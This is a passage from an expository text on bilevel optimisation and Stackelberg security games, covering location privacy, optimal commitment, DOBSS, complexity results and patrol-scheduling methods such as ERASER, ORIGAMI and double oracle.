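which means that he only makes guesses whose error is the smallest for the report he has seen.

For a linear follower problem, the KKT conditions identify the best responses exactly. For a non-linear one, they need convexity and a condition like Slater's. Beck and colleagues repeat an example from a 2012 paper by Dempe and Dutta that shows what happens when Slater's condition fails. The leader minimises (x − 1)² + y², and the follower minimises x²y subject to y² ≤ 0. Slater's condition fails because no real y satisfies y² < 0. The follower can only choose y = 0, so the leader should choose x = 1, which gives an objective value of 0. But the KKT conditions require x² + 2μy = 0, where μ is the multiplier. With y = 0, this forces x to be 0, which gives the leader an objective value of 1. The reformulation therefore excludes the true solution, a danger that *A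 Surrogate Value Function Formulation for Bilevel Optimization* (2025) also points out.

If the follower's problem isn't convex, the error can go the other way. Salas warns that the KKT conditions may then admit replies that are better than all nearby replies but not the best overall. The leader would then be planning against an attacker who misses the best reply.

Even where the KKT conditions are exact, the resulting problem is usually hard. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) notes that it is generally nonconvex, even if all the leader's functions are convex. According to Pujara and Sinha, the either-or conditions turn it into a mixed-integer program. Solvers for smooth nonlinear problems can avoid the integer variables, but they often find only local solutions. Beck and colleagues show that a local solution of the KKT version need not be a local solution of the bilevel problem.

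### Why the privacy problem stays linear

Duality explains why the location game avoids all of this. For a fixed mechanism, the dual of the attacker's problem is to maximise Σₒ x(o) subject to x(o) ≤ E(o, ŝ). Shokri's new variables are therefore the dual variables of the attacker's problem, although he proves the result without mentioning duality.

The general recipe would also keep the attack q and require its error to be no larger than Σₒ x(o), a constraint that contains products of the user's probabilities and the attacker's. The user can leave out both the attack and this constraint, because any admissible x(o) add up to a lower bound on the error of every attack. Once the sum reaches dₘ, she has the privacy she needs whichever attack is used. This works because the attacker tries to reduce the same error that she needs to keep high, and because his attack doesn't affect her quality loss.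 A motorway agency can't drop the drivers' routes in this way, because its revenue depends on which roads they take.

It also helps that the mechanism changes the attacker's errors but not the guesses available to him, since he may guess any place after any report. If the user's choice of mechanism could restrict his guesses, it would enter his constraints, and the dual would contain products of the user's variables and the dual variables.

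The same structure is common in *robust optimisation*, where a designer wants a plan that works for every value of some uncertain quantity. Goerigk and colleagues show how to treat the uncertainty as a follower whose only aim is to do harm, and they describe the replacement by duality as one of the field's main techniques. *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compares this technique with the full bilevel recipe on route-finding, packing and investment problems. The full recipe usually took longer because it adds the follower's own variables and constraints and a condition that his reply is optimal, which makes the programs larger. In these problems the designer's choice also changes what the harmful follower can do, so even the shorter version contained products of variables, which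 the location program does not contain.

If the attacker wants something other than the smallest error as the user measures it, Shokri's constraints still protect her but may be wasteful. Suppose the user measures privacy in kilometres, while the attacker only cares how often he guesses her exact location. The program guarantees her dₘ kilometres against every attack, including his. But he may never use the attack that minimises his error in kilometres, so she may be sending more false reports than she needs to. To find the least wasteful mechanism against his actual behaviour, she would have to put his objective back into the problem.

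### Differential privacy has no loop

Some definitions of privacy don't involve an attack at all. *Differential privacy*, which computer scientists first proposed for statistical databases, limits how strongly the output of a mechanism can depend on the secret. In the form that Shokri uses for locations, it requires

p(o|s) ≤ exp(ε · δ(s, s′)) · p(o|s′)

for every report o and every pair of places s and s′. Here δ(s, s′) is a distance between the places, and ε is a positive number that the user chooses. A small ε means that nearby places must produce each report with nearly the same probability, so the report says little about which of them is the true one.

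This condition contains neither the attack q nor the user's habits π, so minimising her quality loss under it is a linear program from the start. The attacker still moves second and can choose his best response, but nothing in her problem depends on it. The program has more constraints, because each one compares two places for one report. With 300 places there are about 27 million. Shokri proposes dropping the constraints for places that are far apart, which are the least restrictive, to get an approximate solution faster.

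Differential privacy distinguishes between mechanisms that give the attacker the same average error. Suppose a phone picks its report by coin toss when the user is at home, but always reports "clinic" from the clinic. A report of "home" then proves that the user isn't at the clinic, so the mechanism fails the differential privacy condition for every ε, however large. A phone that reports the wrong place three times in ten at both locations satisfies the condition with ε = ln(7/3), or about 0.85, if the distance between the places is 1. No other mechanism that satisfies the condition with that ε reports the wrong place less often on average.

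However, differential privacy doesn't determine how often an attacker will be right. Suppose the user is at home 99 per cent of the time. The phone that reports the wrong place three times in ten still meets the condition with the same ε, because ε doesn't depend on her habits. But the attacker's best strategy is now to guess home whatever the phone reports, and he is wrong only 1 per cent of the time.

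Shokri therefore combines the two requirements. Both are linear in the user's probabilities, so a single linear program can minimise her quality loss subject to both. In the original example, with the user at home 60 per cent of the time, requiring 30 per cent error and ε = ln(7/3) gives the phone that reports a false location three times in ten. The quality loss is 0.3, no more than under either requirement alone.

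## Attackers with their own aims, and what stays hard

Shokri's program stays linear because his attacker tries to reduce the same error that the user wants to keep high. Many attackers have other aims. A burglar wants goods he can sell and a low risk of arrest, and he doesn't care how much the owner will miss her photographs. A defender who knows her attacker's aims can plan for what he will do, which may harm her much less than the worst he could do.

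Paruchuri and colleagues begin their 2008 paper on patrols with a small general-sum game. The defender chooses a row and the attacker a column, and each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Row a gives the defender 1 more than row b in either column. If the two choose at the same time, she therefore plays a, he plays his best reply, c, and she gets 2. The pair (a, c) is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

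A defender who planned for the worst would also play a. Column c is worse for her whichever row she plays, and a is her best row against it, so she can guarantee herself 2 and no more. But this attacker isn't trying to hurt her. Suppose she commits to playing a with probability x. He then expects x from column c and 2(1 − x) from column d, so he prefers d when x is below 2/3. Her payoff in column d is 4x + 3(1 − x) = 3 + x. She gets 3.5 at x = 1/2 and 11/3, or about 3.67, at x = 2/3. If x is any higher, he switches to c and her payoff falls to 1 + x.

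Von Stengel and Zamir proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (2010) that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium of the same game. The reason is simple if the follower breaks ties in her favour. She can commit to her equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is already a best response to it. A leader who has to commit to a pure strategy may do worse. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, whoever has to show a coin first always loses.

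### One linear program for each reply

Conitzer and Sandholm gave a general method for finding the best commitment in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (2006). The attacker always has a best response that leaves nothing to chance, so the defender can go through his pure replies one at a time. For each reply j, she works out how well she could do if she had to make j his best response:

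maximise Σᵢ xᵢ · R(i, j)
subject to Σᵢ xᵢ · C(i, j) ≥ Σᵢ xᵢ · C(i, k) for every other reply k.

Here xᵢ is the probability of row i, R is the defender's payoff and C is the attacker's. The probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. The defender solves one such linear program for each column and keeps the commitment with the highest payoff.

In the example, the program for c maximises 1 + x subject to x ≥ 2/3, which gives a payoff of 2 at x = 1. The program for d maximises 3 + x subject to x ≤ 2/3, which gives 11/3 at x = 2/3. Since 11/3 is larger than 2, the defender commits to x = 2/3. In other games, the program for a column j may have no solution because another column always gives the attacker a higher payoff. The defender can skip j, since the attacker will never choose it.

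A three-row game from Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala's *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* shows the geometry.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The attacker gets 1 if he plays Left against Up, Centre against Middle or Right against Down, and nothing otherwise. He therefore plays the column that matches the defender's most likely row. Her mixed strategies form a triangle with a pure strategy at each corner, and his replies divide it into three regions. Where he plays Left, she earns four times the probability of Middle. That probability can't exceed the probability of Up, or he would switch to Centre, so her best choice is to play Up and Middle half the time each, for a payoff of 2. Where he plays Centre, her best payoff is 2/3, from playing all three rows equally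 often. Where he plays Right, it is 1, from always playing Down. The highest of the three payoffs is 2, so she mixes Up and Middle equally.

The method's running time is polynomial only in the size of the payoff table. A game with 50 columns needs 50 linear programs, each with one variable per row. In the location problem, the columns are the deterministic attacks, so solving for an attacker with his own aims and 300 places to guess from would take about 10⁷⁴³ programs.

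Conitzer and Korzhyk showed in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (2011) that the separate programs can be combined into one, with a variable for each cell of the table. Each variable can be read as the probability that the defender draws that cell, tells the attacker its column and plays its row herself. The constraints ensure that he never gains by ignoring her advice. With one attacker, she gains nothing over an ordinary commitment by varying that advice. If an optimal solution used two columns, she could always recommend the one with the higher average payoff for her, keeping the mix of rows she plays with it, and he would still have no reason to disobey.

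Conitzer and Korzhyk compared the two versions on 50 × 50 games from a standard generator of test games. The merged program has 2,500 variables, while the older method solves 50 programs with 50 variables each. The merged program was usually much faster, with random zero-sum games the only exception. The researchers suggest that a solver given all the columns together can quickly discard the poor ones. Early trials on larger games were less promising, probably because the merged program needs more memory.

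### When the attacker is indifferent

At x = 2/3 in the game with rows a and b, the attacker gets 2/3 from either column. The defender's 11/3 therefore depends on how the attacker breaks the tie.

| Probability of a | His reply | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | d | 3.6 |
| 0.66 | d | 3.66 |
| 0.666 | d | 3.666 |
| 2/3, tie broken in her favour | d | 11/3 |
| 2/3, tie broken against her | c | 5/3 |

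If he breaks ties against her, she has no best commitment. For any value she picks below 2/3, a slightly larger one gives her a higher payoff, but 2/3 itself gives her only 5/3. As the value nears 2/3 from below, her payoff approaches 11/3 but never reaches it. To avoid this, most authors assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti (2018), in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games*, call such behaviour unlikely in real-world applications and give an exact algorithm for followers who break ties against the leader.

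Often the assumption matters little, because the defender can give the attacker a small reason to choose the reply she wants. If she wants him to prefer d by a margin m, she needs 2(1 − x) − x ≥ m. The best x is then (2 − m)/3, and her payoff is 11/3 − m/3, so a margin of 0.03 lowers her payoff by 0.01. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make a similar point in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), where the leader can also promise to transfer utility to the follower depending on the outcome. The leader could break any tie with a small bonus, but there is no optimal bonus, because a smaller one would always work too.

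A margin can't help if two replies give the attacker the same payoff whatever the defender does. Suppose the game had another column that always gave him the same payoff as d and gave her 0. If he broke ties against her, he would choose the new column whenever d was among his best replies. Her best commitment would then be to always play a, for a payoff of 2.

The defender also needs a margin if she isn't sure of the attacker's payoffs. Suppose the 2 in the bottom right cell is really 1.9. The attacker then prefers d only while x is below 1.9/2.9, or about 0.655. A defender who commits to 2/3 gets 5/3 instead of 11/3, so an error of 5 per cent in one number reduces her payoff by more than half. With x = 0.65 she would have received 3.65.

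Letchford and colleagues studied how a leader could learn where these boundaries lie. In each round, she commits to a mixed strategy and observes the reply. If two of her strategies draw different replies, a boundary lies between them, and she can find it by repeatedly halving the interval. The number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions, as long as no region that matters is too small. The follower must also answer each round honestly, without trying to mislead her about later ones. They concede that the losses from learning this way may be too great in security, where each experiment could invite a real attack.

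### Several types of attacker

Suppose the defender faces either a thief or a vandal, with equal probability. The thief has the payoffs in the original table. The vandal gets 4 if he plays c against b, 1 if he plays d against a, and nothing otherwise. The defender's payoffs are the same against both. The vandal expects 4(1 − x) from c and x from d, so he prefers d only if x is at least 0.8.

| Thief | Vandal | Probability of a | Defender's best average payoff |
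|---|---|---|---|
| d | c | up to 2/3 | 8/3, at x = 2/3 |
| c | c | 2/3 to 0.8 | 1.8, at x = 0.8 |
| c | d | 0.8 or more | 3, at x = 1 |
| d | d | none | impossible |

The defender would like both the thief and the vandal to play d, but no commitment achieves this. Her best choice is to always play a, which gives up on the thief and earns 4 against the vandal.

The table is the older method at work, with one linear program for each joint reply. With L types and Q actions each, it needs Qᴸ programs. This is why Paruchuri and colleagues developed DOBSS, the Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver, which replaces them with one mixed-integer program. ("Bayesian" refers to the known probabilities of the types.)

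The derivation begins with a single attacker. Let v be the reward from his best response, and let q(j) be 1 if he plays j and 0 if he doesn't. Exactly one q(j) is 1. The optimality conditions then take the form

0 ≤ v − Σᵢ xᵢ · C(i, j) ≤ (1 − q(j)) · M for every reply j,

where M is a large constant. The left inequality prevents any reply from paying more than v. For the reply he plays, the right side is 0, so that reply must pay exactly v. For the other replies, the right side is M, which is too large to restrict anything.

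M only has to be at least the largest possible difference between two of the attacker's payoffs. In the paper's experiments, all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so M = 1 is enough. In other bilevel programs, a safe value can be much harder to find, and a value that is too small may exclude the true solution. In *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, Sugishita and Carvalho (2025) give a counterexample to a published theorem whose proof changed a program without updating its values of M.

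When there are several attacker types, DOBSS gives each type l its own copy of these conditions, with its own v and q, while all copies share the defender's probabilities xᵢ. Treating the types separately does not change the optimum, because the best joint reply combines each type's own best action.

One obstacle remains. If type l appears with probability π(l), the defender's average payoff is

Σ π(l) · R(i, j, l) · xᵢ · q(j, l),

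summed over all rows, replies and types. It contains products of variables, so it isn't linear. DOBSS replaces each product xᵢ · q(j, l) with a new variable z(i, j, l). For each type, these variables form a table with a row for each of the defender's actions and a column for each reply. Linear constraints then make the tables behave like products:

- The entries for each type add up to 1.
- The total of each column is at least q(j, l), so the column the attacker chooses contains the whole 1 and the others contain only zeros.
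- The total of each row is the same for every type, because it is the defender's probability xᵢ.

With x = 2/3 in the example, the thief's table has 2/3 and 1/3 in column d, and the vandal's has the same numbers in column c. The defender's average payoff is now a weighted sum of the entries, which comes to 8/3 as before. The replacement is exact because one factor in each product is always 0 or 1, and it would not be exact if both factors were probabilities that could take any value.

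### What DOBSS saves

Paruchuri and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a security robot visits two houses in some order and a robber chooses one house to rob. The robber is easier to catch if his house comes early on the route. With four houses there are 4 × 3 = 12 routes, so X = 12 and Q = 4. Against 14 types of robber (L = 14), the older method solves 4¹⁴ = 268,435,456 linear programs. DOBSS solves one program with X · Q · L = 672 continuous variables and Q · L = 56 yes-or-no variables.

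Each of the older method's programs is also enormous in its standard form, because it compares one joint reply with all the others. Each program could instead use 14 × 3 = 42 comparisons, because a joint reply is best if each type's action is at least as good as that type's three alternatives. But there would still be 268 million programs to solve.

A solver handles the yes-or-no variables by *branch and bound*. It first lets them take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program whose optimal value is an upper bound on the defender's payoff. It then sets one of the variables to 0 and to 1 in turn, calculates a new bound for each case, and repeats the process within each case. Whenever a branch's bound is no higher than the payoff of the best commitment found so far, the solver can discard every joint reply in that branch.

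The tests ran on a Pentium 4 computer with one gigabyte of memory and used twenty random games for each combination of houses and types. Each run had a limit of 1,800 seconds. With two houses and 14 types, the older method needed about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS less than 0.1. With three houses, the older method could handle seven types within the limit, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under 10 seconds. With four houses, the older method got no further than five types, while DOBSS reached 14.

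DOBSS also reached a limit when there were more houses. The paper gives results for up to 12 types with five houses, 9 with six and 8 with seven, because DOBSS ran out of time on almost all the games with more types.

| Houses | Types | Joint replies | Yes-or-no variables | Continuous variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 16,384 | 28 | 56 |
| 3 | 14 | 4.8 million | 42 | 252 |
| 4 | 14 | 268 million | 56 | 672 |
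| 5 | 12 | 244 million | 60 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 9 | 10 million | 54 | 1,620 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.8 million | 56 | 2,352 |

For five, six and seven houses, the limit was between 54 and 60 yes-or-no variables, although the number of joint replies at that point varied by a factor of about 40. The number of yes-or-no variables therefore seems to predict running time better than the number of joint replies does, but there are only three cases, and the number of continuous variables was growing too. Newer computers and solvers would raise the limits, but each additional type still multiplies the worst case by the number of houses.

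The same experiments suggest how much the defender gains from commitment. A rival method, MIP-Nash, looks for the best equilibrium of the game in which both sides choose at the same time. Its strategies were as good for the defender as the best commitment with two or three houses, but almost 8 per cent worse on average with four. Another rival, ASAP, limits how finely the defender can randomise. It did 0.5 per cent worse than the best commitment with two houses and 13.3 per cent worse with four, partly because it sometimes wrongly reported that no solution existed, which was scored as zero.

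### What NP-hardness means here

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment against several attacker types is NP-hard, so it is unsurprising that DOBSS takes exponential time in the worst case. Salas informally defines P as the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP as the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. If they are different, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

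NP-hardness doesn't establish how much longer than polynomial time an algorithm must take. To say more, theorists often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them.

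OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) runs in time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). Any lower bound for commitment or bilevel problems that assumed the hypothesis is therefore no longer supported.

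NP-hardness never depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and the stated running time, exp(n/√log n), still grows faster than any power of n. The result also doesn't make patrols easier to plan. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves this running time is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

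Letchford and colleagues show that even approximating the best commitment is hard when there are many attacker types. If the defender's payoffs are never negative, she can find the best commitment against each of the L types separately and keep the one with the highest average payoff over all types. This guarantees her at least 1/L of the best possible payoff, or about 7 per cent with 14 types. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better share as the number of types grows, even if each type has only two actions.

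The proof starts from a network of points and builds a game with one attacker type for each point. If two points are linked, no commitment can make both their types choose the reply the defender wants, just as she can't make both the thief and the vandal play d. Any types that do all choose it under one commitment therefore correspond to a set of points with no links between them. An algorithm that always found a good commitment would also find a large set like this, a problem that is hard even to approximate. However, this is the worst case. In the patrol games with four houses and 14 types, DOBSS found the exact optimum in minutes.

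If the defender doesn't know how likely each type is, she may want to maximise her lowest payoff across the types. Letchford and colleagues prove that this is even harder to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell whether she can secure a payoff of 1 against every type or must get 0 against one of them.

The defender may also know the attacker's payoffs only as ranges. One of the paper's examples can be described as a courier who takes one of two roads while a robber waits on one of them. The robber values a successful ambush on each road at somewhere between 1 and 2, and the two values may differ. If the courier takes the left road less than a third of the time, the robber will certainly wait on the right, so she gets through less than a third of the time. If she takes each road half the time, she can't predict where he will wait, but she gets through half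 the time either way, which is the best she can guarantee. Finding the best guarantee is easy in this example but NP-hard in general.

### A third player

Adding a third player also makes the problem NP-hard, even if each player has only one type. After the leader commits, the two followers play a game against each other, which may have several equilibria. Conitzer and Korzhyk point out that finding the best equilibrium for the leader is already NP-hard, and hard to approximate.

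The difficulty disappears if the leader can send each follower a private recommendation. The merged linear program extends to any number of players and can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. With two or more followers, the recommendations can also increase the leader's payoff.

In the paper's example, the manager of a wildlife refuge wants a lion to come out into the open, where there are two places it can appear. She gets 1 if the lion appears at one while she is at the other, and 2 if they are at the same one. The lion wants to avoid people and can hide. A photographer wants to be where the lion is, but would rather stay home than go out and miss it. The manager tosses a coin to choose her place, tells the lion to go to the other, and always advises the photographer to stay home. Neither of them gains by ignoring her, and she always gets 1.

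Without recommendations, she can get at most 1/2. If she randomises between the two places, the lion hides to be safe. If she commits to one, the lion can appear at the other at most half the time, because otherwise the photographer would go there too.

### Linear programs at both levels

Commitment problems are one branch of bilevel optimisation. In a *linear bilevel program*, both levels are linear programs, and the leader's choice enters the follower's constraints. Sugishita and Carvalho credit Jeroslow with proving in 1985 that this problem is NP-hard. More recently, Buchheim proved that the yes-or-no version, deciding whether the leader can reach a given objective value, is in NP. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP is called *NP-complete*.

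Linear bilevel programs remain NP-hard even when the two sides have exactly opposite aims. The location problem is easy both because the aims are opposite and because the user's mechanism leaves the attacker free to make any guess.

Sugishita and Carvalho prove that the problem is NP-complete even if the leader chooses only one number, which lies between 0 and 1 and appears in only one of the follower's constraints. They construct a follower whose best response gives the digits of that number in base 3. For instance, 10/27 is 1/3 + 0/9 + 1/27, so its digits are 1, 0, 1, and the follower sets three variables to true, false and true. As the leader's number moves from 0 to 1, the follower's variables take every combination of true and false, so choosing the best number is as hard as finding a combination that satisfies a given formula.

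Their proof also shows that the problem is NP-hard if the follower breaks ties against the leader. They give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a choice that no small change improves. But the leader may not know how good that choice is, because deciding whether a given choice is the best overall is hard too.

Restricting the follower does help, because the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of his variables or constraints is fixed. At his best response, each constraint either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero. With ten constraints there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the leader can solve a linear program for each. Conitzer and Sandholm use the same approach in another setting, and in both settings it fails if the number of combinations grows exponentially.

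### Attackers with whole-number choices

Suppose a homeowner can lock some items away before a burglar arrives. The burglar then packs the most valuable load he can from the rest into a bag that holds a limited weight. He must take each item whole or leave it, so his problem is an integer program, and finding the best response to even one given defence may be NP-hard.

This moves the defender's problem into a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger. A typical problem in Σ₂ᵖ is to decide whether one side has a choice that works against every choice of the other. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in NP, but to check a proposed defence here, it has to rule out every attack.

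Jeroslow proved in 1985 that bilevel linear programs with only yes-or-no variables are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, extended the result to variables that can be whole numbers of any size, a question that had been open for more than 40 years. The hard part was showing that these problems are no harder than Σ₂ᵖ, because with unlimited whole numbers a solution might have been too long to write down. The paper also covers cases where the number of variables at one or both levels is fixed.

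| Variables at both levels | No restriction | Few for the leader | Few for the follower | Few for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any real number | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
| Yes or no | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Any whole number | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |

(Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to questions in NP. It lies between NP and Σ₂ᵖ.)

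In the yes-or-no case, the problem can be Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if the two sides have opposite aims and the follower has only one constraint, such as the weight limit of the burglar's bag. However, the proof relies on large coefficients. If every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 and the follower has a fixed number of constraints, the problem is only NP-complete.

The higher complexity class also limits how compact a reformulation can be. DOBSS replaces 268 million linear programs with one program of 728 variables, although in the worst case a solver must still examine 268 million joint replies. When the lower level has whole-number choices, even a reformulation this compact is unlikely to exist. According to *An Exact Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Stochastic Problem* (2026), a Σ₂ᵖ-hard bilevel problem has no single-level mixed-integer linear reformulation of polynomial size unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ, which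 theorists consider highly unlikely.

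## Solver tests on security games too large to write down

Many patrol problems are too large for solvers like DOBSS because the full list of the defender's assignments doesn't fit in memory. Researchers have tested two ways around this. One replaces the list with a probability for each target, and the other lists only the assignments that turn out to be needed.

### One probability for each target

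In the games of Kiekintveld and colleagues, payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard is there, so each target needs four payoffs, two for each side. In their example, the defender gets 5 and the attacker −10 if the attacked target has a guard, and the defender gets −20 and the attacker 30 if it doesn't. A game with a hundred targets needs 400 payoffs, however many guards there are.

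The defender's strategy can be described more compactly in the same way. If c(t) is the probability that a guard is at target t, an attack there gives the defender 5c(t) − 20(1 − c(t)) on average, whichever assignments produce that probability. She therefore only has to choose these probabilities, which can't add up to more than the number of guards.

The paper's first method, ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of Security Resources), chooses these probabilities with a mixed-integer program:

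maximise d
subject to d ≤ D(t) + (1 − a(t)) · Z and
0 ≤ k − A(t) ≤ (1 − a(t)) · Z for every target t,
Σ a(t) = 1 and Σ c(t) ≤ m.

D(t) and A(t) are the defender's and the attacker's expected payoffs from an attack on t, m is the number of guards, and Z is a large constant. The variable a(t) is 1 for the target the attacker chooses and 0 for the others. The first line makes d the defender's payoff at the attacked target and has no effect for the other targets. The second line is the best-response condition from DOBSS.

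This program has one yes-or-no variable for each target. The defender could avoid these variables by instead solving one linear program for each target, as in Conitzer and Sandholm's method. The problem can therefore be solved in time polynomial in the number of targets, however many assignments there are.

Kiekintveld and colleagues compared ERASER with DOBSS on random games with five guards. With 20 targets, which allow 15,504 assignments, DOBSS took 4.68 minutes on average and ERASER took 0.002 seconds. DOBSS ran out of memory on larger games. The gap was smaller but still wide on the airport and air-marshal games.

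| Game | Assignments | DOBSS | Compact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport dog patrols | 784 | 0.94 s | 0.23 s |
| Air marshals, small | about 6,000 | 4.74 s | 0.09 s |
| Air marshals, large | about 85,000 | out of memory after 435.6 s | 1.57 s |

Each time in the table is an average over 20 runs of one game, so the table doesn't show how much the times vary between games. The air-marshal tests used real flight data but invented payoffs. They also needed an extended version, ERASER-C, because a marshal protects two flights by flying out and back.

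### Making targets equally attractive

The second method, ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference), also assumes that a guard at the attacked target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, which lets it run without a solver.

Suppose two guards protect four buildings, A, B, C and D, which are worth 10, 8, 4 and 2 to an attacker. He gets nothing if he meets a guard. ORIGAMI starts with the most attractive building and works down the list:

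1. Without guards, he would attack A. Guarding A with probability 0.2 reduces its expected value to 8, the same as B's.
2. Guarding A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5 reduces both to 4, the same as C's. This uses 1.1 guards.
3. Reducing all three to 2, the value of D, would take 0.8 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.05 guards, which is more than she has. She instead divides the remaining 0.9 among A, B and C in such a way that they stay equally attractive.

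The final probabilities are 15/19 for A, 14/19 for B and 9/19 for C. The attacker expects 40/19, or about 2.1, from attacking any of the three, so he has no reason to attack D, even though D has no guard.

The defender can't improve on this. To protect the attacked building better, she would have to take coverage from one of the other two, and the attacker would go there instead. Her own payoffs only determine which of the three equally attractive buildings he attacks if he breaks ties in her favour. Her best strategy is the one that minimises the attacker's payoff, even if the game isn't zero-sum.

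ORIGAMI also stops if a building reaches full coverage. Suppose an attack on A were worth 5 to the attacker even with a guard there. The defender would guard A all the time and B with probability 0.375, which holds the attacker to 5 at both. The remaining 0.625 of a guard couldn't reduce his payoff further.

ORIGAMI is one of the methods that solved the games with 3,000 targets in seconds, while ERASER needed 13 minutes. In a single trial with a million targets and 10,000 guards, ORIGAMI took 1.51 hours. The published version updates the coverage probabilities each time it adds a target, and the paper notes that a binary search for the final set of targets would be faster.

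### From probabilities to schedules

The guards still need to know where to go each day. If any guard can protect any target, some random mixture of assignments always produces the required probabilities. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2017) uses comb sampling to find one easily.

In the example with four buildings, the defender lays the probabilities end to end on a line of length 2. A covers the part from 0 to 15/19, B the part from 15/19 to 29/19, and C the rest. Each day she draws a random number z between 0 and 1 and sends guards to the buildings at z and z + 1. No building covers a length greater than 1, so the two guards never go to the same one. They go to A and B with probability 10/19, to A and C with probability 5/19, and to B and C with probability 4/19. With 100 targets and 10 guards, this procedure uses at most 100 different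 assignments.

Restrictions on where guards can go may make the probabilities ERASER-C computes impossible to achieve. Suppose there are three air marshals and six flights in two groups of three, and each marshal can take any two flights from the same group. ERASER-C could give each of the six possible pairs a probability of 1/2, which uses three marshals on average. Each flight belongs to two pairs, so the program would count every flight as fully protected. But three marshals can protect at most five flights, because covering one whole group takes two marshals and the third can cover only two flights in the other. The best achievable randomised schedule therefore protects each flight with probability 5/6.

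The trouble arises because the pairs in each group form a cycle of odd length. Kiekintveld and colleagues note that their air-marshal schedules contain no odd cycles, presumably because each schedule joins an outbound flight to a return flight. With realistic data, simple methods produced schedules that came close to the calculated probabilities.

On road networks the error can be much larger. Jain and colleagues examine an earlier method, RANGER, that gives each road a checkpoint probability and adds up these probabilities along the attacker's route. In their example, the police have two checkpoints, three parallel roads lead to a target worth 1, and a single road leads on from there to a second target worth 2. RANGER assigns a checkpoint probability of 3/5 to each parallel road and 1/5 to the last road. It therefore calculates a 4/5 probability of catching an attacker on his way to the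 second target.

This sum counts the days with checkpoints on both of his roads twice. If the police treat the parallel roads alike, that happens with probability 1/15, so they really catch him with probability 11/15. He then expects 2 × 4/15 = 8/15, or about 0.53, where RANGER predicts 0.4. The best strategy holds him to 4/9, or about 0.44. (The paper puts his payoff under RANGER at 4/5 or more in this example, but its own general formula gives 8/15.)

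The loss grows with the value of the second target. If that target is worth 100, the attacker gets about 17 against RANGER. The police could limit him to 2/3 by always blocking the last road and choosing one of the parallel roads at random.

Jain and colleagues also tested RANGER on parts of Mumbai's road network, with target values that averaged 500. Its strategy was worse than the best one in 90 per cent of trials with 45 junctions and in every trial with 129. The average loss was 215 with 45 junctions and 250 with 129.

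Whether road probabilities are enough depends on what happens when the two sides meet. *Layered Graph Security Games*, by Černý, Ling and colleagues, studies games in which an attacker and a patrol each choose a route. If the attacker pays a fine at each meeting and can continue, his expected fines are a sum over the roads. Each side then needs only the probability of using each road, and a linear program finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. If the first meeting ends his journey, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard. The routes are the same in both games, so only the payoffs make the second game harder to solve.

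### Adding strategies only when they help

The *double oracle* keeps the exact payoffs and works with a short list of strategies. Jain and colleagues credit it to a 2003 paper by McMahan, Gordon and Blum. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a player's best response among all of that player's pure strategies. The method works as follows:

1. Choose one or more pure strategies for each side.
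2. Solve the small game in which both sides can use only these strategies. This is a linear program, and its solution is a mixed strategy for each side.
3. Find the defender's best response to the attacker's mixed strategy, and the attacker's best response to hers.
4. Add these responses to the lists and return to step 2, unless neither of them improves on the result of the small game.

In a small example, one guard protects the same four buildings, with values 10, 8, 4 and 2. The first lists contain only "guard A" and "attack A".

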